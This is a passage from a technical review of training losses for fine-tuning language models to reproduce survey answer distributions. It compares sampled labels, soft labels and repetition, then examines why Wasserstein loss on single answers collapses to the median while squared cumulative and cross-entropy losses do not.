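The proofs for the other three methods work because cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the average loss over many labels equals the loss on the average label. The same holds for forward KL, which equals cross-entropy on a hard label because a hard label has zero entropy. Reverse KL is infinite for any hard label, and Wasserstein distance has a different minimum when the labels are sampled, as the section on losses that use the order of a rating scale explains.

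### The price of sampling

A single sampled answer can move the model in the wrong direction, even though the expected gradient equals the soft-label gradient. For the overconfident prediction q = (0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.50, 0.10), the soft-label gradient on the logit of option 4, "Agree", is +0.15, so training lowers that logit. If the sampled answer is "Agree", the gradient is 0.50 − 1 = −0.50, and training raises the logit. With any other answer, the gradient is +0.50. "Agree" is sampled 35% of the time, so the average gradient is 0.65 × 0.50 − 0.35 × 0.50 = 0.15, the same as the soft-label gradient.

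Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, give the general formula. Write e_y for the vector with 1 at the sampled answer and 0 elsewhere. The gradient in the logits is q − e_y, in which only e_y is random. Entry k of e_y is 1 with probability pₖ, so its variance is pₖ(1 − pₖ). Two different entries are never both 1, so their covariance is −pⱼpₖ. In matrix form,

Cov(q − e_y) = Diag(p) − ppᵀ

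where Diag(p) has the shares on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adding up the variances gives the amount by which sampling increases the expected squared length of the gradient:

E‖q − e_y‖² = ‖q − p‖² + 1 − Σₖ pₖ²

In the running example, the five variances are 0.09, 0.16, 0.1875, 0.2275 and 0.09, which sum to 0.755. The sum is also the probability that two randomly chosen respondents give different answers. It is zero when respondents are unanimous and 0.8 when they split evenly over five options, so sampling is noisiest on the questions that divide people most.

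The squared length of the soft-label gradient, ‖q − p‖², is 0.03 here, about 1/25 of the noise. Averaging about 25 independent draws would reduce the noise to that size. The noise doesn't depend on q, so it remains even when the prediction is exactly right and the soft-label gradient is zero. Sampled answers then keep moving the model away from the right prediction, so the step size has to shrink towards the end of training.

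How much this matters depends on what the model is learning. For a tendency shared by many prompts, such as overusing the letter "A", the noise in different examples largely cancels within a batch. For one group's opinion on one question, only repeated draws for that pair and answers to closely related prompts reduce the noise. Using copies with fixed answer counts has an advantage here, because "Agree" appears exactly seven times in 20 copies, whereas in 20 random draws the number would vary by about two either way.

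### Label formats compared on survey data

Suh and colleagues compared three label formats by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on their Pew data. The figures are average Wasserstein distances from the human answers.

| Training labels | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Most common answer | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| Repetition, 50 copies | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| Repetition, 100 copies | 0.107 | 0.123 |
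| Soft labels | 0.106 | 0.121 |

Training on the most common answer achieved only about 15% of the improvement from soft labels on OpinionQA and a third on the General Social Survey. It may have helped because a model that can't predict the most common answer with confidence spreads its probability across several answers.

Repetition came close to soft labels, as the algebra predicts. Suh and colleagues write that the remaining gap is larger than the rounding error, 1/(2N), but in their figures it is smaller. The gaps are 0.004 and 0.009 with 50 copies, where the formula gives 0.01, and 0.001 and 0.002 with 100 copies, where it gives 0.005. Rounding may not be the whole cause, because small random errors in the targets should partly cancel across questions. The table gives one figure for each format and no measure of variation between training runs, so a gap of 0.001 is weak evidence of a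 real difference.

The stronger argument for soft labels is that they require fewer training examples. Making a hundred copies of each of about 70,000 distributions produces 7 million examples, while a single example with a soft label conveys each distribution exactly. Suh and colleagues did not test fresh sampling, which needs no extra copies.

### Sampled labels on images

The most careful test of fresh sampling, by Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, uses CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs that many people have sorted into ten categories such as "cat" and "dog". For each random seed, they trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, from scratch on 80% of the photographs for 200 epochs and tested it on the rest. Their main measure is the cross-entropy between the distribution of the annotators' labels and the network's prediction, so lower is better.

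Besides fresh sampling, they tested a method they call multipass, which shuffles each photograph's votes once and then uses the next vote in that order in each epoch. This spreads the repetition across epochs and uses every vote once before reusing any.

With the full set of votes, sampled and soft labels performed equally well. Over ten seeds, sampled labels had a cross-entropy of 0.505 and soft labels 0.510, each with a standard deviation of about 0.025. Their accuracies were within 0.1 percentage points of each other, at about 87%. Majority-vote labels had a cross-entropy of 0.728, although their accuracy was only about one percentage point lower. Multipass had a cross-entropy of 0.494 over five seeds. When the researchers shuffled the distributions between photographs before sampling, cross-entropy rose to 2.297, almost exactly that of a uniform guess over ten categories. Sampled labels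 can therefore be noisy, but each must come from the right photograph's distribution.

They also simulated having fewer annotators by drawing 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per photograph. They scored the results against the full distribution.

| Votes per photograph | Soft labels | Fresh sampling | Multipass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
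| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

Single labels did better in every row, and so did a second run of multipass with the votes in a different fixed order. In nine of the twelve comparisons, the difference went the same way in all five seeds. However, five seeds can't give a one-sided p-value below 0.031, and none of the differences is significant after correcting for twelve comparisons. The experiment is also noisy enough that soft labels did worse with 50 votes than with 25.

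If the advantage is real, it can't come from a better target, because sampling from five votes has the same expected loss as a soft label made from those votes, sampling error included. More likely, labels that change during training make it harder for the network to memorise a poor estimate. The gains were larger for photographs whose few votes misrepresented the full distribution, though the correlation was weak (0.05 to 0.16). *To Aggregate or Not?* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) similarly finds, in theory, that separate labels beat aggregated ones when labels are few or very noisy. However, it addresses how to remove errors from labels, and disagreement in a survey isn't error.

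Sampling works better when the labels are redrawn often. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's network scored 0.503 when each photograph got a newly sampled label every epoch. Keeping each label for 5, 10 or 50 epochs worsened the score to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669 respectively. At 50 epochs per label, the network trained on at most four different labels per photograph in the whole run, long enough on each to memorise it.

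Training on sampled labels also led to flatter minima than training on soft labels. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh measured how sharply the loss curves upwards as the network's weights move away from their final values. The steepest curvature was 105 with sampled labels and 242 with soft labels. The test scores were the same, although many researchers associate flatter minima with better performance on new data. Multipass, which uses its labels in a fixed order, reached equally flat minima, so random sampling can't be the only cause. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh say they have observed the link between single labels and flatness but have not derived it.

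### What may carry over to language models

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh acknowledge their study's main limits: it used one set of images and one small network, ran five seeds in the comparisons with few votes, and simulated sparse votes by subsampling. For surveys, another limit is that most of the photographs are easy to label. The annotators' votes have an average entropy of about 0.15 nats, calculated by subtracting the KL divergence they report from the cross-entropy, compared with 1.50 nats in the running example. Sampling noise grows with disagreement, so there may be a penalty on opinion questions even though there was none on these photographs.

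The algebra carries over to language models because it holds for any softmax. There is also evidence from language-model distillation that noisy but unbiased targets work. Distillation trains a small "student" model to match the next-token probabilities of a larger "teacher". *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the teacher's full distribution with a few tokens sampled from it. With about 12 distinct tokens per position, a student of 300 million parameters reached a loss of 2.75, the same as with the full distribution. With only 2.4, it reached 2.77.

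Keeping the teacher's 12 most probable tokens instead gave 2.87, and the student became overconfident. Like training on the most common answer, though less severely, this fails because averaging cannot restore the options that the labels leave out. The gradient from the top 12 tokens pointed 58 degrees away from the correct one, compared with 4 degrees for the sampled tokens.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Distillation with Errors*, computed each logit gradient exactly and then passed back a sparse random estimate of it with the same expected value. Average benchmark scores for three Qwen3 students stayed within 0.2 points of those from exact gradients. They argue that small-batch training is already noisy, so a little more noise does no harm. However, both distillation studies took several samples per position and trained on tens of millions of tokens or more, and neither involved LoRA or surveys.

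Survey fine-tuning is usually short, so fresh sampling can miss some answers. Huang and colleagues trained for one epoch when adapting a model to a sample of answers, and *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 for three. In three epochs, the model sees at most three sampled answers for a given group and question. In the running example, there is a 73% chance that none of them is "Strongly disagree". Where the shares are known, soft labels or repetition avoid this problem.

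The harm from keeping labels fixed is probably smaller in short runs, because a model that sees an example only once or twice has less chance to memorise it. LoRA may reduce the harm further by limiting how many parameters training can adjust. Any advantage that sampled labels gain from preventing memorisation when there are few respondents may shrink for the same reasons. No one appears to have tested either point on survey data.

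AdamW also complicates comparisons between label formats, because the way it rescales steps makes the effective steps smaller when labels are noisier, even at the same learning rate. A fair test would tune the learning rate separately for each format.

Training on one answer at a time is sometimes the only option. The GPT-4.1 study used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which takes example texts as targets, so distributions have to be supplied as individual answers. The same approach extends naturally to answers longer than one token, which a later section covers.

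### What individual records add

If the prompt names only the group, individual answers provide no useful information beyond the group's answer shares. The total loss over n respondents is −n Σₖ pₖ ln qₖ, which depends on the answers only through the shares pₖ and the number of people. Individual records help when they contain details that the table of shares leaves out.

Suppose half of the group in the running example drive to work. The drivers' answers have the distribution (0.18, 0.32, 0.28, 0.18, 0.04) and the others' have (0.02, 0.08, 0.22, 0.52, 0.16), which average to p. The lowest expected loss is 1.496, the entropy of p, if the model's input doesn't include whether each person drives, and 1.357 if it does. With that information, the model can also predict the result for a town where 80% of people drive, which can't be worked out from p alone.

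Separate tables for each attribute are not enough either. Say 60% of women and 40% of men agree with a statement, as do 60% of young people and 40% of older people, and all four combinations are equally common. Agreement could then be 70% among young women, 50% among young men and older women, and 30% among older men. It could also be 90% among young women, 30% among young men and older women, and 50% among older men. Both patterns give the same four published figures, so telling them apart requires records that give each person's age and sex together.

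The obvious shortcut, giving every member of a group the group's shares as a soft label, makes matters worse by teaching the model that the members are all alike. Javanmard, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Aggregate responses*, analyse this choice. They compare fitting each individual prediction to the group's result with fitting only the average prediction, and show that the former is a regularised version of the latter. With squared error the reason is easy to see. If fᵢ is the prediction for person i, f̄ the average prediction and ȳ the group's average answer, then

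average of (fᵢ − ȳ)² = (f̄ − ȳ)² + variance of the fᵢ

The variance term penalises any difference between members. That can be useful when the data are noisy, but not when the researcher wants to study those differences.

Splitting records by several attributes at once leaves very few people in each cell. Huang and colleagues handle this by assuming that changing one attribute, such as moving from the countryside to a city, shifts answers in the same way whatever a person's other attributes are. They estimate each shift from many pairs of subgroups and train the model to match it. With Qwen3-4B, this reduced the average Wasserstein distance from 0.121 with KL training alone to 0.106. The assumption would fail for the 90%, 30%, 30% and 50% pattern above, where being young raises agreement among women and lowers it among men.

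Background usually explains less of the variance in people's answers than the 24% or so that driving explains in the invented example. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) predicted 83 outcomes in two US surveys from census-style characteristics. Conventional machine-learning predictions made survey averages as precise as adding 7% to 12% more respondents would have. By their formula, that corresponds to explaining only about 7% to 11% of the variance. Even a perfect model would therefore have to predict a wide spread of answers for people with a given background.

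Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of this kind of training for social science, *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. Their dataset, SocSci210, has 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 people in 210 experiments. Each prompt contains one participant's demographic details, the material they saw and a question. The researchers trained on 170 experiments and tested on the other 40. They measured Wasserstein distance on a scale from 0 to 1, and defined accuracy as 100% minus the average error as a percentage of the answer scale.

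| Model | Distance before | Distance after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.219 | 0.153 | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.205 | 0.151 | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| Uniform guess | 0.203 | | 61.2% | |

Answer distributions improved, but guesses about individuals got slightly worse. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that this happened because accuracy conflicts with a realistic spread of answers, as described earlier. In the running example, always answering "Neither" scores 76% by their measure, while drawing answers from the exact distribution scores 68%.

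They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer a participant's real answer to a different answer from someone else. For Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy rose to 74.0%, but the distance only fell to 0.181. This is expected from the loss, which is minimised when the model's original probability for each answer is multiplied by a power of the ratio of that answer's frequency among people like the participant to its frequency among everyone. The model therefore learns how people differ but keeps its original errors about how people answer overall. To learn a distribution from individual answers, the loss must also be a proper scoring rule.

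Kolluri and colleagues' estimate of the limit set by sampling noise, 0.125, seems too high, so there may be more room for improvement than it implies. Their experiments average about 1,900 people and six conditions, or roughly 300 people per condition, and resampling 300 people would move the running example's distribution by only about 0.02. Their trained Llama3-8B also scored 0.077 on new conditions within familiar experiments, below the 0.090 they give as the limit for that test.

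Adding participants from the same experiments soon stopped helping, and most of the gain came from the first 10% of participants. A few hundred answers are enough to estimate a question's distribution closely, so further answers mainly reduce noise that is already small. Kolluri and colleagues did not train a model on group shares from the same data, so their results don't show how much the participants' individual details contributed.

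Other projects use individual records from different sources. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes Centaur, a version of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fine-tuned on data from 160 experiments. It predicted people's choices more accurately after this training. *Aplaud* (2026) sets the task of predicting one person's answers to new questions from the answers that person has already given, which group shares can't support. Records that link a respondent's answers also let a model learn which opinions go together, as discussed in the section on the spread of answers.

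## Wasserstein and other losses that use the order of a rating scale

Cross-entropy ignores the order of the answer options. In the running example, it penalises moving 0.10 of probability from "Agree" to "Strongly disagree" no more than moving it to "Strongly agree". Wasserstein distance and related losses penalise the longer move more. But with several of them, unlike with cross-entropy, a model trained on one answer at a time learns the wrong distribution.

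### Moving probability along a scale

To compute Wasserstein distance, treat the prediction as piles of probability that have to be rearranged into the target. Let Tᵢⱼ be the amount that moves from option i to option j. The amounts leaving option i must add up to qᵢ, and the amounts arriving at option j must add up to pⱼ. The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that satisfies both conditions:

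W(p, q) = min over T of Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ |i − j|

Finding the cheapest plan usually takes linear programming, but Martinez, Haurilet and colleagues (2016), in *Relaxed Earth Mover's Distances for Chain- and Tree-connected Spaces*, use a much simpler formula for categories that lie along a line. Probability that moves from option i to option j crosses |i − j| boundaries between neighbouring options, so the total cost is the total amount crossing boundaries. Options 1 to k hold F_q(k) before the move and F_p(k) after it, so at least |F_q(k) − F_p(k)| must cross the boundary above option k. A plan that fills the target's options from lowest to highest never carries probability both ways across the same boundary, so it crosses each one with exactly that minimum. Therefore

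W(p, q) = Σₖ |F_q(k) − F_p(k)|, with k running from 1 to n − 1

The target's cumulative distribution is (0.10, 0.30, 0.55, 0.90, 1). Moving 0.10 of the probability from "Agree" to "Strongly agree" changes only the fourth value, to 0.80, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.10. Moving it to "Strongly disagree" instead raises each of the first three values by 0.10, so the distance is 0.30. The cumulative distribution of the overconfident prediction (0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.50, 0.10) differs from the target's by 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0 at the first four values, which add up to the 0.30 found earlier.

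The means of two distributions differ by at most the Wasserstein distance between them, because the mean on a scale from 1 to n is n minus the sum of the first n − 1 cumulative values. In the overconfident prediction, every gap between the cumulative values has the same sign or is zero, so the difference between the means (3.45 and 3.15) equals the Wasserstein distance of 0.30.

If the options have values a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ that are not one unit apart, each gap is weighted by the step aₖ₊₁ − aₖ. *ChronoCulture* (2026), a test of how well models follow cultural attitudes over time, uses this version and divides the result by the length of the scale, aₙ − a₁. This division matters more in training than in evaluation because, without it, a ten-point question can contribute three times as much loss as a four-point one, so training will favor questions with longer scales.

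### How the loss moves the logits

Under softmax, ∂qᵢ/∂zⱼ = qᵢ(1[i = j] − qⱼ). Adding this up over options 1 to k gives the effect of one logit on a cumulative value:

∂F_q(k)/∂zⱼ = qⱼ (1[j ≤ k] − F_q(k))

The derivative of an absolute value is its sign, so the gradient of the Wasserstein distance is

∂W/∂zⱼ = Σₖ sign(F_q(k) − F_p(k)) · qⱼ (1[j ≤ k] − F_q(k))

where the sign counts as zero if the gap is exactly zero. For the overconfident prediction this gives (−0.118, −0.203, −0.070, +0.325, +0.065), compared with (−0.05, −0.05, −0.05, +0.15, 0) for cross-entropy. The difference on option 5 is the effect of order. "Strongly agree" already has the right probability, but the prediction as a whole sits too high on the scale, so moving probability from there to either "disagree" option would shorten the distance.

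The squared cumulative loss replaces the absolute gaps with squared ones:

C(p, q) = Σₖ (F_q(k) − F_p(k))²

The gradient of the squared CDF loss contains 2(F_q(k) − F_p(k)), where the Wasserstein gradient contains only the sign of that difference. The table gives the gradient on the logit of "Agree" under each loss for three predictions.

| Prediction | Cross-entropy | Wasserstein | Squared cumulative |
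|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, 0.50 on "Agree" | 0.150 | 0.325 | 0.083 |
| Same errors, one hundredth the size | 0.0015 | 0.333 | 0.0008 |
| 0.996 on "Agree", 0.001 on each other option | 0.646 | 0.007 | 0.005 |

As the prediction approaches the target, the cross-entropy gradient shrinks with the error but the Wasserstein gradient doesn't. Training with a fixed step size therefore keeps overshooting the target, first in one direction and then in the other. Martinez and colleagues had trouble getting networks to converge with this loss. They attribute the problem to its second derivative, which is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient doesn't indicate how close the minimum is. Squaring the gaps fixes this, and Hou, Yu and Samaras (2016), in *Squared Earth Mover's Distance-based Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks*, also chose the squared form because it usually converges faster.

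Squaring doesn't help when the model starts out almost certain of one answer. Both gradients contain the factor qⱼ, so an option with almost no probability gets almost no gradient, just as under reverse KL. In the bottom row, the Wasserstein gradient on "Agree" is about 93 times smaller than the cross-entropy gradient. The Wasserstein loss also raises "Strongly disagree" three times as fast as "Neither", although far fewer people chose it, because probability placed at the far end narrows more of the gaps between the cumulative distributions at once. Instruction-tuned models often start out roughly this certain, so an order-aware loss on its own is a poor choice for them.

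### Single answers teach the median

So far the target has been the whole distribution. Suppose instead that the model trains on one respondent's answer at a time, which works perfectly well with cross-entropy. All of the probability then has to move to the answer y, so the distance is Σᵢ qᵢ |i − y|. Averaged over respondents, the loss is

E[W] = Σᵢ qᵢ D(i), where D(i) = Σ_y p_y |i − y|

D(i) is the average distance from option i to people's answers and doesn't depend on the prediction. The expected loss is therefore a weighted average of fixed numbers, which is minimized by putting all the weight on the smallest one. In the running example, D is (2.15, 1.35, 0.95, 1.05, 1.85), so the best prediction gives "Neither" a probability of 1.

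The option with the smallest D is always the median. Moving the prediction from option i to option i + 1 takes it one step further from every respondent who answered i or lower and one step closer to everyone else, so D(i + 1) − D(i) = 2F_p(i) − 1. This difference is negative while fewer than half of the answers lie at or below i, and positive once more than half do.

| Prediction | Expected Wasserstein loss | Expected squared cumulative loss |
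|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 1.275 | 0.638 |
| Overconfident, 0.50 on "Agree" | 1.210 | 0.673 |
| All on "Agree" | 1.050 | 1.050 |
| All on "Neither" | 0.950 | 0.950 |

The true distribution comes last under Wasserstein loss. The polarised group used earlier, with shares (0.45, 0.04, 0.02, 0.04, 0.45), also has a median of "Neither", so a model trained on single answers with this loss would learn to predict "Neither" for everyone, although only 2% of the group hold that opinion.

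The squared cumulative loss avoids this. For a single answer, the target's cumulative value at option k is 1 if y ≤ k and 0 otherwise, and it equals 1 with probability F_p(k). The usual split of a mean squared error into bias and variance then gives

E[C] = Σₖ (F_q(k) − F_p(k))² + Σₖ F_p(k)(1 − F_p(k))

The right-hand sum, 0.638 here, doesn't depend on the prediction. The other sum is zero only when the two cumulative distributions are equal, so the expected loss is lowest when the prediction matches the true distribution.

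Weather forecasters have long used this loss under the name ranked probability score. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) traces it to work by Epstein in 1969 and describes it as the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast, applied to cumulative probabilities. With two options, it equals the Brier score. Some authors divide it by n − 1, which changes only its scale.

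Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* that Wasserstein gradients estimated from samples are generally biased. With two outcomes and one sample per step, the expected gradient depends on the true probability but not on the model's prediction, so training pushes the prediction to 0 or 1. They also showed that among losses that raise the cumulative gaps to some power, only the squared one, which they call the Cramér distance, gives the right gradient on average.

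Their experiments show the same failure in training. They trained a network to predict the year a song was written, between 1922 and 2011, from 90 measurements of its sound. Every label was a single year. The network trained on Wasserstein loss did clearly worse than the one trained on squared loss, even when measured by Wasserstein loss. Squared loss also beat KL on that measure and on root mean squared error, but its log likelihood was slightly worse.

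Pooling a few answers into each label reduces the bias without removing it. Wasserstein loss then pulls each cumulative value towards the median of its sample estimates rather than their mean. Suppose the model is trained on many groups of five people, all drawn from the population in the running example, and can't tell the groups apart. Nobody strongly disagrees in 59% of the groups, and the same percentage have nobody who strongly agrees, so the median share of each extreme is zero. The prediction with the lowest expected loss is (0, 0.20, 0.40, 0.40, 0), which has a variance of 0.56, while the population's variance is 1.33.

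Even with exact targets, a model trained with Wasserstein loss can learn the wrong distribution. If 60% of its examples come from a group with answer shares (0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.50), 40% come from a group with those shares reversed, and the prompt doesn't distinguish the groups, the loss is lowest when the model predicts the larger group's distribution. Cross-entropy and the squared cumulative loss are both lowest at the 60:40 mixture, which is what a poll of everyone would find.

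This problem does no harm when each question has one right answer, because a point mass is then the correct prediction. *Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models* (Fei, Lu and colleagues, 2025) could therefore use the plain distance to teach language models to write digits. On arithmetic, it raised the accuracy of four models by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points over cross-entropy and lowered the accuracy of a fifth model by 0.1 points. Success on such tasks is not evidence that the loss suits survey answers.

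### Other ways to build in the order

A five-point scale contains four yes-or-no questions: is the answer at or below option 1, option 2, and so on? Adding up the cross-entropies of those four questions gives a loss that might be called threshold cross-entropy:

−Σₖ [F_p(k) ln F_q(k) + (1 − F_p(k)) ln(1 − F_q(k))]

Each part is a proper scoring rule, so the sum is lowest at the true distribution even when the training data are single answers. The sum also has a large gradient when the model is almost certain of one answer, because the derivative of each part has F_q(k)(1 − F_q(k)) in its denominator, which is then close to zero at every threshold. For the prediction with 0.996 on "Agree", the gradient on that option's logit is 1.04, larger than under ordinary cross-entropy.

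Cumulative Jensen-Shannon divergence applies the Jensen-Shannon formula to cumulative shares instead of each option's own share. *Predicting Aesthetic Score Distribution through Cumulative Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2017) used it to predict the distribution of people's ratings of a photograph, and *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) used it to fine-tune a language model on ratings of sarcasm and paraphrase. If each term uses only the pair F_p(k) and F_q(k), the result depends on which end of the scale comes first. The overconfident prediction has a loss of 0.015 when the options are listed from "Strongly disagree" upwards and 0.007 when the list is reversed. Averaging the two directions would remove the discrepancy. The divergence is also unsuitable for training on single answers, because the average loss over them is not lowest at the true distribution.

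*Ordinal log-loss* penalises the model for the probability it puts on wrong answers, and more heavily the further they are from the right one:

−Σ_{k≠y} |k − y|^α ln(1 − qₖ)

*Exploring Ordinality in Text Classification* (Kasa, Goel and colleagues, 2024) lists ordinal log-loss as a proper scoring rule, but under its definition the loss only has to be lowest when the prediction matches a hard label. For survey distributions, the expected loss must be lowest when the prediction matches the distribution of answers, and ordinal log-loss fails this stricter test. With α = 1, the expected loss over the respondents in the running example is lowest at (0, 0.19, 0.43, 0.37, 0), which gives both extremes zero probability. Using a soft label doesn't help if the loss is still an average over the answers in that label. Kasa and colleagues also mix ordinal log-loss with cross-entropy, which keeps the extremes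 above zero but leaves a bias towards the middle.

Another approach keeps cross-entropy and changes the target. In *Teaching Metric Distance to Discrete Autoregressive Language Models*, Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025) replace a hard label with a distribution that peaks at the label. Each option's share is proportional to exp(−d/τ), where d is its distance from the label and τ sets the width. Their example with single digits uses squared distance and τ = 1. Smoothing every answer in the running example this way gives the target (0.12, 0.20, 0.26, 0.28, 0.15), which is more spread out than the real answers. They add this loss to ordinary cross-entropy with a weight of 0.1, which would shift each share here by less than one percentage point.

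Smoothing assumes that neighbouring options have similar shares. *Regularization-Based Methods for Ordinal Quantification* (2023), a paper on estimating how common each category is in a dataset, argues that real distributions over ordered categories tend to be smooth and gives several examples. Smoothing may help when a share comes from a handful of respondents, but it can only distort shares that are already accurate.

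The table shows what a model would learn from single answers in the running example if it minimised each loss exactly. Ordinal log-loss uses α = 1, the smoothed targets use τ = 1 with no added cross-entropy, and cumulative Jensen-Shannon adds up probabilities from the low end of the scale.

| Loss | Best prediction | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, squared cumulative or threshold cross-entropy | (0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.10) | 1.33 |
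| Wasserstein | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Ordinal log-loss | (0, 0.19, 0.43, 0.37, 0) | 0.54 |
| Cumulative Jensen-Shannon | (0.00, 0.11, 0.29, 0.47, 0.14) | 0.73 |
| Distance-smoothed targets | (0.12, 0.20, 0.26, 0.28, 0.15) | 1.51 |

With exact soft labels, Wasserstein and cumulative Jensen-Shannon are lowest at the true distribution as well. Ordinal log-loss and smoothed targets keep their biases.

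Another approach from statistics builds the order into the model's predictions. An ordered-threshold model computes a single score s and divides the number line into intervals at learned thresholds ζ₁ < ζ₂ < …, so that F_q(k) = σ(ζₖ − s), where σ is the logistic function. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, apply this model to people's judgements of how much better one chatbot reply is than another. They train it either by maximum likelihood or with an "all-threshold" loss, which adds a penalty for every threshold the score is on the wrong side of. The logistic form of the all-threshold loss is the threshold cross-entropy above with σ(ζₖ − s) in place of F_q(k).

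The thresholds are learned from the data, so nobody has to decide how far apart the options are. But this approach makes a strong assumption about how groups differ. If all groups share the thresholds for a question, changing a group's score can shift its opinion up or down the scale but can't split it towards both ends. Thresholds that fit the running example exactly can't also fit the polarised group, whatever its score. A language model with a separate logit for each option doesn't have this limit.

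Losses also differ in how strongly they respond to order. *Ordinal Label-Distribution Learning with Constrained Asymmetric Priors for Imbalanced Retinal Grading* (2025), on grading eye disease from photographs, describes a quadratic loss that compares the errors on every pair of grades and gives more weight to pairs that are further apart. With weights equal to the distance, moving 0.10 of the probability from "Agree" to "Strongly disagree" gives a loss only 1.2 times as large as moving it to "Strongly agree". The ratio is 3 for the squared cumulative loss.

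### Mixing order with cross-entropy

Most people who use an order-aware loss add it to cross-entropy. The squared cumulative loss works well in this combination because both losses are lowest at the true distribution, so their sum is too, for any positive weights. Cross-entropy also provides the gradient needed to raise options the model gives almost no probability, which they would otherwise lack. Adding plain Wasserstein loss to cross-entropy is also common. Bellemare and colleagues note that two earlier teams had to combine Wasserstein loss with KL to get good results, and suspect that biased gradients were the reason.

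There is no agreed weight for the distance term relative to cross-entropy. Martinez and colleagues mixed the two equally, while Hou and colleagues kept the distance term three to four times smaller than cross-entropy. *RubriX* (2026), a model that grades text against a rubric, continuously adjusts the weight so that the ranked probability score contributes as much as cross-entropy on average.

That last recipe suits hard labels but would work poorly with soft ones. Cross-entropy on a soft label never falls below the entropy of the answers, 1.496 in the running example, but the squared cumulative loss can fall to zero. The recipe would set a weight of about 180 for the overconfident prediction, and the weight would rise as the fit improved until it reached *RubriX*'s cap of 1,000. Balancing against KL, which can also fall to zero, would give a weight of about 7.

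### When the scale is not a ruler

All of these losses require the order of the options, and most also assume that the steps between them are equal. Hou and colleagues explicitly define the distance between categories i and j as |i − j|, but the steps on survey scales are often unequal.

"Don't know" and "Refused" have no position on the scale. If a dataset stores "Don't know" as option 6, after "Strongly agree", the loss treats "Neither" as being as far from "Don't know" as "Agree" is from "Strongly disagree". If researchers drop these answers, as they usually do, the model learns nothing about who declines to answer. Researchers could instead split the loss, using cross-entropy for whether people give a substantive answer and an order-aware loss for which one they give. Martinez and colleagues also derive a version of the distance for categories arranged in a tree, which would allow "Don't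 know" to sit on a separate branch, though someone would still have to choose the branch's length.

Unequal steps between options are easy to add to the formula, but they are hard to justify. For example, a question about how often people attend religious services might offer the options never, once a year, monthly, weekly and daily. Measured in days a year, these are 0, 1, 12, 52 and 365, so the step from weekly to daily makes up 86% of the scale. A loss with these distances would depend almost entirely on the error in the predicted share who attend daily. An agreement scale has no natural unit, and the distance from "Agree" to "Strongly agree" may well differ from the distance between "Neither" and "Agree".

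Distances can also be estimated from data. Hou and colleagues estimated them from a network's internal features while it learned to sort photographs of faces into eight age groups. The estimated distance from the group aged 15 to 20 was smaller to the group aged 25 to 32 (0.24) than to the group aged 8 to 13 (0.31). Networks trained with learned distances were about as accurate as those trained with equal steps, which suggests that the exact spacing matters little, at least for ages.

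Wrong distances are also a limited concern mathematically, because the squared cumulative loss is lowest at the true distribution for any positive weights on the gaps. They affect which errors remain, but not the model's target. They don't affect the median trap either, because the median depends only on the order of the answers.

A neutral midpoint is harder to place on the scale, because "Neither" can mean a moderate view, indifference or no opinion. In Afsharrad and colleagues' data, the middle category explicitly covers both "about equal" and "unsure". An order-aware loss treats it as halfway between agreement and disagreement, so an uncertain model is penalised less for choosing it than for choosing the wrong side. The coin-toss model from the discussion of forward and reverse KL could not match a polarised group. When its coin is chosen to minimise Wasserstein distance, it lands heads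 about 61% of the time, and the model predicts that 34% of people will say "Neither" when only 2% do.

The answer options for some questions have no natural order. Suppose three parties appear on a ballot in alphabetical order and get 40%, 15% and 45% of the vote. A model trained on single answers with plain Wasserstein loss would learn to predict that everyone votes for the party with 15%, because it is in the middle of the list. If every pair of parties is the same distance apart, Wasserstein distance no longer depends on the order and reduces to half the sum of the absolute errors. Chung and colleagues' method uses ordinary hard labels where no natural distance exists. Suh and colleagues also tried Wasserstein loss, but mostly trained with KL because it doesn't need an order.

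If the prompt lists the answers in random order to counter a model's preference for "A", the cumulative sums must follow the order of the rating scale, not the order of the letters. *PACT* (Lin, 2026), a method for training models that answer with a single letter, maps the letters back to the original order before computing any loss.

### Is order worth training on?

Order-aware losses are useful mainly because models never match the survey exactly, so it matters which errors remain. A researcher who reports average agreement, or the share who agree at all, would rather have the model confuse "Agree" with "Strongly agree" than with "Disagree". Some researchers, such as Jo, also evaluate their models by Wasserstein distance but train them with cross-entropy, which doesn't directly target that measure.

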